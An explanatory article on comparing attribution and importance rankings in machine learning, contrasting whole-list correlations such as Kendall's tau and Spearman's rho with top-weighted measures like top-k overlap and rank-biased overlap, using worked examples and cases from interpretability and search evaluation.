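# Top-weighted ranking metrics for comparing attribution and importance methods

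## What do attribution methods rank, and how are two rankings compared?

An attribution method scores each item in a set by how much it contributed to a machine-learning model's output. The items may be features of the input, components inside the model, or examples from its training data. To compare two methods, researchers usually sort the items by score under each one and compute a correlation between the two orderings, which gives every part of the list equal weight. A top-weighted ranking metric penalizes errors near the top of the list more than errors lower down. The choice of metric matters because people who use attribution scores mostly act on the few highest ones.

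Work on attribution to features, components and training data developed in separate research communities with separate vocabularies. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that all three communities are solving one problem with the same tools, namely perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. The same ranking metrics apply to all three, because a metric's input is just two ordered lists.

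### One case of each kind

COMPAS is a tool that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict COMPAS ratings from seven features, including age, race, number of prior offences and length of stay in jail, using a dataset of 4,937 defendants. They then applied six attribution methods to the network's predictions, each of which gives every defendant seven scores, one per feature. LIME, for instance, switches a defendant's features on and off, records how the network's output changes, and fits a small linear model whose coefficients become the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory to estimate the average change in the output when a feature is added to different subsets of the other features.

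Attribution methods can rank a model's components, such as the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Attention heads move information from one position in a text to another. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and on sentences of this type it scores the right name above the other 99.3% of the time. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested which heads were responsible. They took each head's activation from a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, substituted it along the direct route from that head to the output, and measured the change in the gap between the model's scores for Mary and John. The gap shrank substantially for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head), which means they had been widening it in favour of the right name. It grew substantially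 for heads 10.7 and 11.10, which had been reducing it, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model hedge.

Training examples are harder, because the exact test for a single example is to delete it, retrain the model and see what changed. This is infeasible for millions of sentences, so influence functions estimate the result from gradients. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used three versions of them to score about 5 million training sentences for queries such as "The boy hurt himself", where the model has to know that the pronoun can't be "herself". To check the scores, they also trained a second model without the sentences that contained reflexive pronouns. At training sizes of 1.3 and 5.6 billion tokens, the second model did no better than chance on such queries, which is decent evidence that the ability came from the removed sentences.

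### From scores to a ranking

A ranking keeps the order of the scores but discards their sizes. This loses information, but raw scores from different methods rarely share a scale. For example, a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 considered the values from different methods not directly comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, and in what order.

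The ranking also depends on whether the researcher sorts by signed or absolute effect. If GPT-2's heads are sorted by signed effect, with the most helpful first, heads 10.7 and 11.10 are at the bottom. Sorting by absolute effect puts them near the top, because few heads have a stronger direct effect in either direction. A researcher can use the signed ordering to find heads that help the model get the name right, or the absolute ordering to find heads that matter whether they help or hurt.

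Rankings tend to use absolute values. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's contribution as the size of its effect, though a footnote concedes that the sign may be of interest. The top features of an explanation are likewise typically those with the largest magnitudes. Yet 19 of the 25 data scientists called the sign critical information, and one described two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed on whether a past bankruptcy counted for or against the denial. Absolute rankings can hide such disagreements. If one method's scores are exactly the other's multiplied by −1, their absolute rankings are identical but their signed rankings are reversed, so the correlation is 1 or −1 depending on whether absolute values are taken first. For training data, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth,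 2026) distinguishes the "most influential" examples, which have the largest absolute scores, from the "most helpful" and "most harmful" ones at the two ends of the signed list.

When scores are averages over many prompts, a component's rank can depend on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. A component with an effect of +2 on one prompt and −2 on another has an average effect of 0 but an average absolute effect of 2. Kramár and colleagues average first when they define the true contribution, but take absolute values first in their fast estimate. This keeps opposite effects on different prompts from cancelling and pushing an important component down the list.

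### A reference ranking, or only another method

The second list in a comparison can play two different roles, and papers do not always make clear which one it plays.

Sometimes it is a reference ranking: an ordering that the researcher has reason to trust, usually because it comes from measured effects. Zhang and colleagues call this counterfactual evaluation and find it in use for all three kinds of attribution. The cleanest examples come from model components. Activation patching swaps a component's activation $a$ for its value $a + \delta$ on a matched input, reruns the rest of the model and records the true change in some output measure $M$. Attribution patching replaces the rerun with a gradient:

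$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta .$$

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) treat the measured $\Delta$ as the gold standard. Since $\hat{\Delta}$ is built to approximate $\Delta$, any difference between the two lists is an error in the $\hat{\Delta}$ list.

In other cases there is no reference, and a correlation measures only agreement between methods. With COMPAS, for example, nobody knows the true importance of each feature to the network. Krishna and colleagues compared the six methods pair by pair, and 14 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. When two methods' rankings are negatively correlated for a defendant, at most one of them can be close to the truth for that defendant, but the correlation doesn't show which. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, think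 the question "which is correct?" is usually ill-posed, because each method makes its own assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent, or what baseline to compare with.

High agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are right. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 ways of scoring training documents from four families. The only family whose members clearly agreed by rank correlation was a pair of text-embedding models, which both score a document by its similarity to the text in question. Two such models could agree perfectly and both miss the documents that shaped the output. Schoenegger and Roth say their study doesn't judge the quality of individual methods.

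Some comparisons don't fit clearly into either category. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying reward models (networks that score a chatbot's answers), reports correlations between absolute attribution and absolute patching effect across 64 components. It covers six preference dimensions, with one pair of answers for each. None of the correlations is above 0.3, and the only two that reach statistical significance are negative. For helpfulness, the top three components by attribution are all in layers 29 to 31, while the top three by patching are all in layers 0 and 1. The attribution score here measures what a component adds directly to the final reward, while patching measures whether the reward stays high without the component's normal activation. Because the two methods measure different things, their disagreement gives little reason to call the attribution score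 wrong. It is a good reason not to use that score, which takes less compute, as a substitute for patching, and the paper also advises against doing so.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Two full-list correlations are the most common in both roles. Each runs from −1, when one list is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the lists are identical. Each is also symmetric, so you can't tell from its value whether one of the lists was a reference.

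Spearman's rho works with displacements. Let $n$ be the number of items and $d_i$ the difference between item $i$'s positions in the two lists. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient applied to ranks. It squares the difference between each item's two ranks, so one item that is six places off lowers the coefficient as much as 36 items that are each one place off.

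Kendall's tau works with pairs. There are $n(n-1)/2$ ways to pick two items. A pair is concordant if both lists put the same item of the two first, and discordant otherwise. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2} .$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. Krishna and colleagues also report "pairwise rank agreement", which is the share of pairs in the same order. Without ties, $\tau$ is twice that share minus 1, so the two measures differ only in scale.

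When there are ties, the usual variant is tau-b, which leaves tied pairs out of the numerator and divides by the geometric mean of the numbers of untied pairs in the two lists. Ties are common in this field. For example, the reference for reflexive pronouns sorts 5 million sentences into two groups, those with the property and those without, and does not order the sentences within either group.

### Why the head matters more than the tail

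In the interviews about feature attribution, 21 of 25 data scientists described the set of top features as the most critical information they rely on, and they typically looked at the top 5 to 10. With training data, the share of the ranking that people inspect is far smaller. Sindlinger and colleagues read and classified only the top 10 of 5 million sentences per query, so whether a sentence ranked 3,000th or 3,000,000th did not affect their later work.

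With model components, the reason is the compute that exact testing takes. A prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, about 2.7 billion neuron activations, and testing each one exactly takes a separate run of the model. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the quick estimate as a filter. They test components by activation patching, starting with the largest absolute estimate and stopping when they reach their compute limit, because they reason that users typically care about a small set of top contributors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, test 16 to 128 attention heads per prompt and use checking the largest estimates as a strong baseline. Their method also tests only a short list of components, but it beats the baseline in some settings, partly because it selects components with the largest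 expected errors rather than the largest expected effects.

An error at the cut-off can mean that an important component is never tested. In GPT-2's name-completion task, Zhang and Wang compare the top 20 heads by attribution patching with the top 20 by measured effect. Head L4H11 is 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, so anyone who tests only the top 20 by attribution patching will miss it. If the other 143 heads kept their relative order, this error would lower Spearman's rho by less than 0.001.

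Of the 25 data scientists, 16 also compared particular features wherever they ranked, for example to see whether salary counted for more than credit score in a loan decision. For that purpose, an error in the middle of the list is as bad as one at the top, so a full-list correlation is a reasonable summary.

### Ten items, two methods

A small invented example makes the conflict concrete. Ten items have true effects of 10, 8, 6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their numbers, 1 to 10, follow that order. All the effects are positive, so signed and absolute rankings coincide. Three items matter and seven barely do. Two methods try to recover the order:

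- Method A ranks them 1, 2, 3, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4.
- Method B ranks them 4, 5, 6, 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10.

Method A ranks the three important items correctly and the rest in reverse order. Method B ranks three negligible items above the three important ones but makes no other mistake.

| Item | True effect | Position in A | Position in B | $d^2$ for A | $d^2$ for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
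| 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 10 | 1 | 36 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 9 | 2 | 16 | 9 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 36 | 0 |
| Sum | 26.8 | | | 112 | 54 |

The denominator in rho, $n(n^2-1)$, is 10 × 99 = 990. Rho is therefore 1 − (6 × 112)/990 = 0.321 for method A and 1 − (6 × 54)/990 = 0.673 for method B.

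Tau is calculated from 45 pairs of items. In method A, all 7 × 6/2 = 21 pairs among the seven reversed items are discordant. The other 24 pairs are concordant, so tau is (24 − 21)/45 = 0.067. In method B, the only discordant pairs are the 3 × 3 = 9 that join one of items 1 to 3 with one of items 4 to 6. The other 36 are concordant, which gives a tau of (36 − 9)/45 = 0.600.

Both coefficients score method B well above method A, because method A makes more errors, although only in the tail. But a researcher who can test only three items would find effects totaling 24, out of 26.8 for all items, by testing method A's top three, and 1.8 by testing method B's.

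## Why can a correlation over the whole list favour the wrong method?

Kendall's tau gives every pair of items the same weight, and in a long list nearly all pairs consist of two unimportant items. A method can therefore get a high correlation by ordering the unimportant ones well, even if it misplaces the few items that people act on.

### Counting pairs

A list of 1,000 items has 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs. Of these, 45 contain two top-ten items, and 10 × 990 = 9,900 contain one top-ten item and one of the other 990. So 9,945 pairs, or 2.0% of the total, include a top-ten item.

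Suppose one method orders the top ten items perfectly and shuffles the other 990. All 9,945 pairs that include a top-ten item are concordant. About half the pairs within the tail are concordant, so they cancel out on average, and the expected tau is 9,945/499,500 = 0.020. A second method reverses the top ten and orders everything else correctly. It has only 45 discordant pairs, so its tau is 1 − 90/499,500 = 0.9998.

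The reversal doesn't matter to a user who tests all ten items, because the same ten items are at the top. But suppose a third method moves the top ten to the last ten places and makes no other mistake. Its top ten contains nothing the user wants, yet its tau is still 0.960. Spearman's rho has the same problem, with scores of 0.030 (on average), 0.999998 and 0.941 for the three methods.

In general, if the head has $k$ of the $n$ items, the share of pairs that include at least one head item is

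$$h = 1 - \frac{(n-k)(n-k-1)}{n(n-1)} ,$$

which is close to $2k/n$ when $k$ is small. This share varies enormously between the kinds of list that attribution methods produce:

| List | Items | Head | Pairs that include a head item |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS features | 7 | 3 | 71% |
| Attention heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 10 | 13.5% |
| Invented long list | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0% |
| Training sentences | 5 million | 10 | 0.0004% |

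Tau is a weighted average of two parts, with $h$ as the weight:

$$\tau = h\,\tau_{\text{head}} + (1-h)\,\tau_{\text{tail}} .$$

Here $\tau_{\text{head}}$ is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant pairs, among pairs that include a head item, and $\tau_{\text{tail}}$ is the same for the remaining pairs. In the ten-item example, $h$ is 24/45, or 0.53. Method A has a $\tau_{\text{head}}$ of 1 and a $\tau_{\text{tail}}$ of −1, while method B has 0.25 and 1. Method A's reversed tail is an extreme case, but tau would still favour method B on average if method A had shuffled the tail instead, because method A's expected tau would be 0.533, compared with 0.600 for method B.

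### Why the tail's order is mostly noise

Any measurement of effects contains some noise, for instance because a researcher can only average over so many prompts. Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, model each measured value as the true value $r_i$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $r_i$ is larger than $r_j$, the measurements put the two items in the right order with probability

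$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. What matters is the gap between the two items relative to the noise.

If $\sigma$ = 0.5 in the ten-item example, one round of measurement orders items 1 and 2 (effects of 10 and 8) correctly 99.8% of the time, but items 4 and 5 (effects of 0.7 and 0.6) only 56% of the time. A method that recovered the true order exactly would have an expected tau of only 0.67 over all 45 pairs when scored against the measured order, and nearly all of the shortfall from 1 would come from the tail.

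Hall and Miller (2010), in *Modeling the Variability of Rankings*, explain why this pattern is common. Extreme scores tend to have wide gaps between them, while the rest crowd together. In one example, they used 62 tissue samples to rank 2,000 genes by how well they distinguished colon tumours from normal tissue. The average 90% prediction interval for a gene's rank was 1,400 places wide, although the top four genes were much more stable. If the true values follow an exponential distribution, the number of top places ranked correctly grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of observations, so 16 times the data would at best roughly double it. Adding more items to such a list lengthens the unreliable part and barely changes the number of reliable places. More of the top places are ranked correctly when a few true values are very large.

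Standard rank correlations ignore whether the difference between two scores is statistically significant (Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues, *When Rank Order Isn't Enough*, 2018). Swapping two items whose scores don't differ significantly therefore lowers the correlation as much as a real mistake.

If the reference ranking's tail is random, every method has an expected $\tau_{\text{tail}}$ of zero, so differences in expected tau come only from the head. But chance differences in the tail can easily outweigh those in the head. With 990 tail items, tau between two random orders has a standard deviation of 0.021, slightly more than the 0.020 that a perfect top ten adds. A method that ranks all 1,000 items at random would therefore beat a method with a perfect top ten and a random tail about one time in four.

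### High correlations with a bad head

*A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) ranks about four million English Wikipedia pages by several centrality measures, which score a page's importance from the links around it. Kendall's tau with the harmonic centrality ranking is highest for closeness, at 0.92, and only 0.61 for PageRank. Yet harmonic centrality shares 12 of its top 20 pages with PageRank, including the United States, France and Germany, and none with closeness. The top page by closeness is Kharqan Rural District, and nine of the other 19 are alphabetical lists of members of parliament.

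Closeness gives very high scores to pages that are almost isolated. It agrees almost exactly with harmonic centrality on 89% of pages, which is enough for a high tau, but the pages it misplaces fill the top of its list. The tail is also noisy. Among pages with only one or two incoming links, tau between harmonic centrality and PageRank is just 0.10. When Vigna gave more weight to pairs near the top, the order reversed, and the correlation with harmonic centrality was 0.28 for closeness and 0.92 for PageRank. However, the weighted version also gave 0.65 between closeness and PageRank, which Vigna found suspiciously high.

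Search-engine researchers met the same problem when they compared ways of ranking search systems. *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008) gives an example with eight systems whose true order is 1 to 8. One evaluation method ranks them 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, and another ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6. Each method puts five of the 28 pairs in the wrong order, so tau is 0.6429 for both, even though the first puts the fourth-best system on top and the second ranks the best four correctly. Spearman's rho is also the same for both, at 0.786.

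Their real data come from TREC 8, one round of a yearly evaluation in which research groups run search systems on shared queries and human assessors judge the results. Judging documents is expensive, so researchers look for shortcuts. One is to judge only the first document that each system returns for a query (depth 1), or only the first six (depth 6). Yilmaz and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of systems with the ranking from the full set of judgments:

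| Kendall's tau with the full ranking | All systems | Best ten | Worst ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 0.733 | −0.378 | 0.955 |
| Depth 6 | 0.898 | 0.156 | 0.909 |

Depth 1 puts the best ten systems closer to reverse order than to the right order. At depth 6, tau almost reaches 0.9, the level at which researchers often treat two rankings as effectively equivalent. But tau depends very little on the order of the best ten, because the list has more than 100 systems and the 45 pairs among the best ten are less than 1% of all pairs. Tau also stays the same if both lists are reversed, so a shortcut that was excellent for the best systems and hopeless for the worst could have had the same tau of 0.733.

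In another TREC 8 test, Yilmaz and colleagues used only the documents that a single search run had found. When they added systems with human involvement to a list of fully automatic ones, tau rose from 0.940 to 0.945, but the order at the top got worse. The best system was ranked fourth, and the seventh-best was ranked first. Their AP correlation, which compares each item only with those ranked above it, fell from 0.876 to 0.854.

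The pattern still appears in recent work that replaces human assessors with language models. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, looked at 75 systems from TREC 2024. Tau between the language model's ranking and the human one was 0.89 over the whole list but 0.51 among the best 20 systems. The system ranked first by the model was fifth in the human ranking. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since people judged only 27 queries and similar systems are harder to rank under any method.

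Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared metrics over five years of TREC data. With systems scored by NDCG, the language model's ranking had its highest tau (0.90) in 2020, but also its lowest rank-biased overlap (RBO), a top-weighted measure, at 0.54. In 2019, tau was at its lowest, 0.80, and RBO was 0.93. The systems differed from year to year, and at the paper's setting RBO depends mostly on the first three or four systems, so a swap or two can change it a lot.

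In these search-system lists, the tail raises tau. Clarke and Dietz note that some systems are so much worse than the others that any evaluation can tell them apart. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that researchers can inflate the correlation just by adding systems of widely varying quality. In a typical attribution list, the tail consists of near-zero effects and lowers tau, because nobody can order them reliably. In both cases, tau mostly reflects the tail.

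### A reversal in choosing business metrics

In *The Noise Is the Signal* (October 2026), Provenzano tested several ranking methods and found that the best method for the whole list was not the best for the top of the list. The study is about metric selection, not attribution, but both involve ranking many candidates from noisy data and then using only a few.

Companies that run randomized experiments often care about an outcome that is slow or noisy, such as profit, and make decisions with a faster proxy metric. Provenzano considered 69 candidate proxies and 262 past experiments on one consumer platform. Across experiments, the effect on a good proxy tracks the effect on profit. Nobody knows the true order of the 69 candidates, so Provenzano simulated collections of experiments with the same noise levels, sample sizes and spread of effects as the real collection. In the simulations, the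 true correlation between the effect on each candidate and the effect on profit is known.

Seven procedures then ranked the candidates. The two best were a Deming regression, which corrects for noise in the proxy's measured effects, and the plain correlation between measured effects. Provenzano scored the procedures in three ways. Pair accuracy is the probability that a procedure puts two candidates in the right order, which without ties is tau on another scale. Top-5 regret is the mean true correlation of the best five candidates minus that of the five the procedure chose. Top-5 recovery is the share of the true best five that the procedure chose.

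| Procedure | Pair accuracy | Top-5 regret (lower is better) | Top-5 recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deming regression | 0.853 | 0.0414 | 0.523 |
| Plain correlation | 0.819 | 0.0123 | 0.667 |

Deming regression scores better than the plain correlation over the whole list, but its regret is 3.4 times as high, and it finds an average of 2.6 of the best five candidates, compared with 3.3 for the plain correlation. The plain correlation makes most of its errors in the middle of the list, which a company that wants a shortlist of five never uses. A second way of calibrating the simulation also favoured Deming regression on the whole list and the plain correlation for picking the best five.

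The reversal affects only the top two procedures. The other five finished behind both on all three measures, so a company that looked only at pair accuracy would still have picked the second-best procedure for making a shortlist.

### When the whole list is good enough

*What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?* (Ferro, 2017) is the main evidence that the tail may not matter much. Ferro built 1,326 search systems from standard components and ranked them under eight evaluation measures, which gives 28 pairs of measures. Ferro then calculated the correlation for each pair on many random samples of systems and queries, with and without the weakest quarter of the systems.

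Removing the weak systems lowered the correlations between evaluation measures. For one pair of measures, with 50 queries and 100 systems, tau fell from 0.81 to 0.71. But the order of the 28 pairs, from most to least similar, hardly changed, with an average tau of 0.97 between the old and new orders. Switching from tau to AP correlation produced only five swaps, all between neighbours in that order. The two changes therefore added almost nothing to what was already known about which measures resemble each other.

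This result has two limits. First, dropping the weakest quarter leaves most of the tail in place. Clarke and Dietz saw a similarly small change when they removed the 15 weakest of their 75 systems, which lowered tau from 0.89 to 0.84, whereas keeping only the best 20 lowered it to 0.51. Second, errors in Ferro's data occur throughout the list, and Yilmaz and colleagues prove that tau and AP correlation have the same expected value when errors are spread evenly. Ferro contrasts this with an example from Melucci in which the top ten items are always in reverse order and the others are always correct. The same mistake then gives a tau of 0.526 for a list of 20 items and 0.982 for a list of 100.

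Some uses also depend on the order of the tail. A developer who wants a smaller model may prune the least important components first and stop when performance drops. Suppose the effects in the ten-item example add up. Pruning the last four items in method B's list loses an effect of 1.0, against 2.2 for method A, so method B, which has the higher tau, is better here. But misplacing an important item does the most damage even in pruning. The fifth item from the bottom of method B's list is item 3, which has an effect of 6, so after five removals the total loss is 7.0 for method B and 2.5 for method A.

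Whole-list correlations are also steadier. Zuk and colleagues found that the overlap between two top-k lists is much more sensitive to measurement noise than tau is, and in their cancer data the lists of top genes were very unreliable. Wide score gaps at the very top don't make the overlap more stable if the cut-off falls among items with similar scores. A top-weighted metric measures something closer to what the user needs, but showing that one method beats another on it may take more data.

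### When to expect a reversal

Suppose method A is better than method B on pairs that include a head item. From the formula for tau as a weighted average, method B nevertheless gets the higher tau whenever

$$(1-h)\left(\tau^{B}_{\text{tail}} - \tau^{A}_{\text{tail}}\right) > h\left(\tau^{A}_{\text{head}} - \tau^{B}_{\text{head}}\right).$$

A long list with few important items makes $h$ small. With ten important items out of 1,000, method B's advantage in the tail only has to be 2% as large as method A's advantage at the head for the whole-list correlation to favour B. With the top three of seven COMPAS features, it has to be more than 2.5 times as large. Reversals should therefore be much rarer with short lists of features than with long lists of neurons or training examples.

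A reversal also requires the two methods to make their errors in different parts of the list. If method A is at least as good as the other method in the tail too, the left side is zero or negative, and no reversal is possible, however long the list is.

A noisy tail makes a reversal more likely because methods can differ in $\tau_{\text{tail}}$ by luck. The difference can also be systematic if one method shares its noise with the reference ranking. Provenzano measured this effect in the real experiments. The plain correlation's ranking of proxies had a Spearman correlation of 0.562 with the payoffs when the same customers supplied both the decisions and the payoffs used to judge them, but only 0.249 when different customers supplied each. A researcher who averages effects over prompts can guard against shared noise by measuring the reference ranking on prompts that the attribution method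 hasn't used.

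## How do overlap measures compare the tops of two lists?

An overlap measure counts the items that two lists have in common near the top. The simplest version uses one cut-off, such as the top ten, and ignores everything below it. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) combines the overlap at every depth and gives more weight to depths near the top. It needs no cut-off, but the user must choose how quickly the weights shrink.

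### Top-k overlap and Jaccard similarity

Let $X_k$ be the number of items that both lists have in their first $k$ places. Top-k overlap is that number as a share of $k$. Jaccard similarity divides it by the number of different items in the two top-k lists taken together:

$$O_k = \frac{X_k}{k}, \qquad J_k = \frac{X_k}{2k - X_k} = \frac{O_k}{2 - O_k} .$$

Two lists that share two of their top three items have an overlap of 0.67 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.50. For a single prompt and a fixed $k$, the two measures always rank methods in the same order, because one rises whenever the other does. Their averages over several prompts can rank methods differently. Suppose one method finds all of the true top ten on one prompt and none on another, while a second method finds six on each. The second method has the higher mean overlap, 0.6 to 0.5, but the first has the higher mean Jaccard similarity,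 0.5 to 0.43.

In the ten-item example, top-3 overlap with the true order is 1 for method A and 0 for method B, the opposite of the verdict from tau and rho. Other cut-offs give other answers:

| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap for method A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Overlap for method B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

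Method A scores higher up to a depth of four, and method B scores higher from five to nine. A researcher who happened to report the top six would give method B a perfect score, even though its first three picks are all negligible.

The measure also changes abruptly at the cut-off. With $k$ = 3, an item that slips from third place to fourth lowers the overlap by a third, and slipping further to tenth doesn't lower it any more. Order within the cut-off has no effect. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, point out that two top-ten lists in opposite orders would be rated very close. That is acceptable if the user is going to test all ten items, but not if the user might stop after two.

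### Kendall's distance for lists with different members

Kendall's tau does take account of order, but both lists have to contain the same items, and two top-k lists usually don't. Fagin and colleagues, who wanted to compare search engines, solved this by looking at every pair of items that appears in either list. They assume only that an item missing from a top-k list ranks below everything in it. Each pair then adds a penalty to the distance:

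| Where the two items appear | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Both items in both lists | 0 if the order is the same, 1 if it is opposite |
| Both in one list, only one of them in the other | 0 if the shared item ranks higher in the first list, otherwise 1 |
| One item only in the first list, the other only in the second | 1 |
| Both in one list, neither in the other | $q$ |

Only the last case is ambiguous, because the second list contains no information about the order of the two items. Each such pair adds a penalty of $q$ to the distance. With $q$ = 0, the total is the smallest Kendall distance over all possible completions of the two lists. With $q$ = 1/2, it is the average over those completions.

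The true top three in the ten-item example are 1, 2 and 3, and method B's are 4, 5 and 6. Each of the nine pairs with one item from each list adds a penalty of 1, and each of the six pairs within a single list adds $q$. The distance is therefore 9 + 6$q$, the largest possible for lists of three, while method A's distance is 0. For lists of ten with $q$ = 1/2, the distance is 145 between lists with no items in common, 45 between lists with the same ten items in opposite orders, and 0 between identical lists. Top-k overlap, by contrast, is 1 for both reversed and identical lists.

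This distance can violate the triangle inequality, which matters to anyone who wants to cluster methods by similarity. The lists (1, 2) and (1, 3) are 1 apart, and (1, 3) and (3, 4) are 2 apart, but (1, 2) and (3, 4) are at least 4 apart, which is more than the other two distances combined. The measure therefore isn't a strict metric, but Fagin and colleagues prove that it stays within a constant factor of one, whatever the value of $k$. They also offer a strict metric, which puts every missing item in place $k$ + 1 and adds up the differences in position.

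Neither distance is top-weighted within the list, since swapping the first two items counts as much as swapping the ninth and tenth. Both also still cut the lists off at $k$. Another approach, suggested in the same paper, is to truncate the lists at several depths, compare the sets at each depth, and combine the results.

### From average overlap to RBO

The simplest way to combine depths is average overlap, the mean of $O_1, O_2, \dots, O_k$. Down to a depth of six, it is 0.81 for method A and 0.38 for method B, although method B has the higher overlap at depth six itself. Higher places count for more because an item can contribute only from the depth of its own place onward, so an item in first place can contribute at every depth. With $k$ = 10, the first place carries 29% of the total weight and the tenth carries 1%. These weights depend on $k$, and with $k$ = 3 the first place carries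 61%, so two studies that stop at different depths are using different measures.

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, replaced the equal weights with weights that shrink geometrically, so that the sum can run on for ever:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} O_d , \qquad 0 < p < 1 .$$

RBO is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The lists don't have to be complete or have the same members.

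The weights come from a model of a reader who compares the first item of each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. After each depth, the reader continues with probability $p$ and otherwise stops. The chance of stopping at depth $d$ is $(1-p)p^{d-1}$, so RBO is the expected overlap at the depth where the reader stops. On average, the reader reaches depth $1/(1-p)$, which is 2 for $p = 0.5$ and 10 for $p = 0.9$.

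The top ten places have more influence at $p$ = 0.9 than the stopping probabilities suggest. The first ten depths carry only 65% of the weight, but the top ten items also count towards the overlap at every greater depth. The full share of the weight that falls on the first $d$ places is

$$W_d = 1 - p^d + \frac{d(1-p)}{p}\left[\ln\frac{1}{1-p} - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{p^j}{j}\right] .$$

For $d$ = 10 and $p$ = 0.9, this is 0.651 + 0.204, or about 86%.

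### How the choice of p affects the result

For two complete lists of $n$ items, the overlap at depth $n$ is 1, and the standard way to finish the sum is to assume that it stays there, which adds $p^n$. In the ten-item example, this gives:

| $p$ | Reader's average depth | Weight on the top three places | RBO for method A | RBO for method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 95% | 0.960 | 0.088 |
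| 0.667 | 3 | 87% | 0.908 | 0.234 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 73% | 0.872 | 0.444 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 52% | 0.886 | 0.679 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 19% | 0.965 | 0.928 |

Method A scores higher than method B at every value of $p$, because its lead comes at the shallow depths and is larger in total than method B's lead further down. But the gap between their scores varies widely. Method B looks almost worthless at $p$ = 0.5 and about as good as method A at $p$ = 0.98.

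With other lists, $p$ can also change which one scores higher. Suppose one list puts item 1 first and reverses the other nine, and a second list's only mistake is to swap items 1 and 2. At $p$ = 0.5 the first list scores 0.705 and the second 0.500, but at $p$ = 0.9 the first scores 0.715 and the second 0.900. Someone who will act on a single item should prefer the first list, and nearly everyone else should prefer the second.

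So $p$ should be based on the number of items the user will inspect. If that number is about $k$, setting $p$ = 1 − 1/$k$ makes the reader's average depth equal to $k$ and puts between 85% and 89% of the weight on the top $k$ places, for any $k$ of 2 or more. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features, which corresponds to $p$ between 0.8 and 0.9. A researcher who can test 20 attention heads would use 0.95.

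In the reader model with $p$ = 0.9, the reader stops after the first item 10% of the time and goes past the tenth 35% of the time, which is plausible for a person scanning a list of features. But a researcher with enough compute for exactly 20 tests will run all 20, so plain top-20 overlap suits that case better.

*Semantic Stability in Social Tagging Streams* (2013) is some evidence that the exact value of $p$ often doesn't matter. It used RBO with $p$ = 0.9 on ranked lists of tags, and the results were essentially the same at other values unless $p$ fell below 0.5, where scores fluctuated more. But it compared real tag lists with random ones, which are much easier to tell apart than two decent attribution methods. If two methods are close, it seems wise to report RBO for at least two values of $p$.

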